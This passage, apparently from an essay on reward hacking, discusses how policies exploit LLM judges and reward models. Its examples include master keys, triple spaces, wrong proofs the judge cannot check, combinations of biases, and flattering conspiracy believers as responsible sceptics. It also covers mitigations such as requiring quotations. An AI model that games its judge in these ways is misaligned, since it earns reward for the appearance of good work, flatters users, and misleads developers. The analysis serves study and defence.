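Some exploits fit more than one group. Master keys, for example, probably fool different judges for different reasons. Triple spaces might belong with the exploits that rely on unfamiliar text, or they might work because of an accidental link between spacing and quality in the training data. Nobody has looked inside the reward model to find out which.

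Other exploits don't fit into any of these families. When a rubric leaves out something important, as with the answer that placed Paris in Asia, whoever wrote the rubric is at fault. A convincing but wrong proof can also get a high score because the judge can't follow the mathematics.

### Why a few families can still have endless members

The wrong proof shows why a complete list of biases would not be a complete list of exploits. Zhou and colleagues are right to separate bias from lack of ability when they diagnose a judge, but a policy gets the same reward whichever one it exploits. Lack of ability is a single family of exploits, but it contains every falsehood that the judge can't detect. A more capable judge makes that family smaller, but a more capable policy can produce mistakes that are harder to spot.

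Exploits can also be combined. Hwang and colleagues, for example, found that appeals to consistency and identity together raised scores more than appeals to consistency alone. If a response can trigger any of 12 biases, there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible combinations. A developer who tests each bias separately could find all 12 too weak to matter and still miss a combination that works.

An endless family of exploits is manageable if one repair covers all of it. For example, a judge that requires a quotation for each point it credits doesn't need a list of every possible boast. An open list is also less worrying if most of its entries never come up in training. In the answers that Wang and colleagues sampled, 5 of their 17 candidates, including triple spaces, had a measured frequency of 0.0%, but 6 others appeared in more than 10% of answers. The most common, at 33%, was telling believers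 in conspiracy theories that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism.
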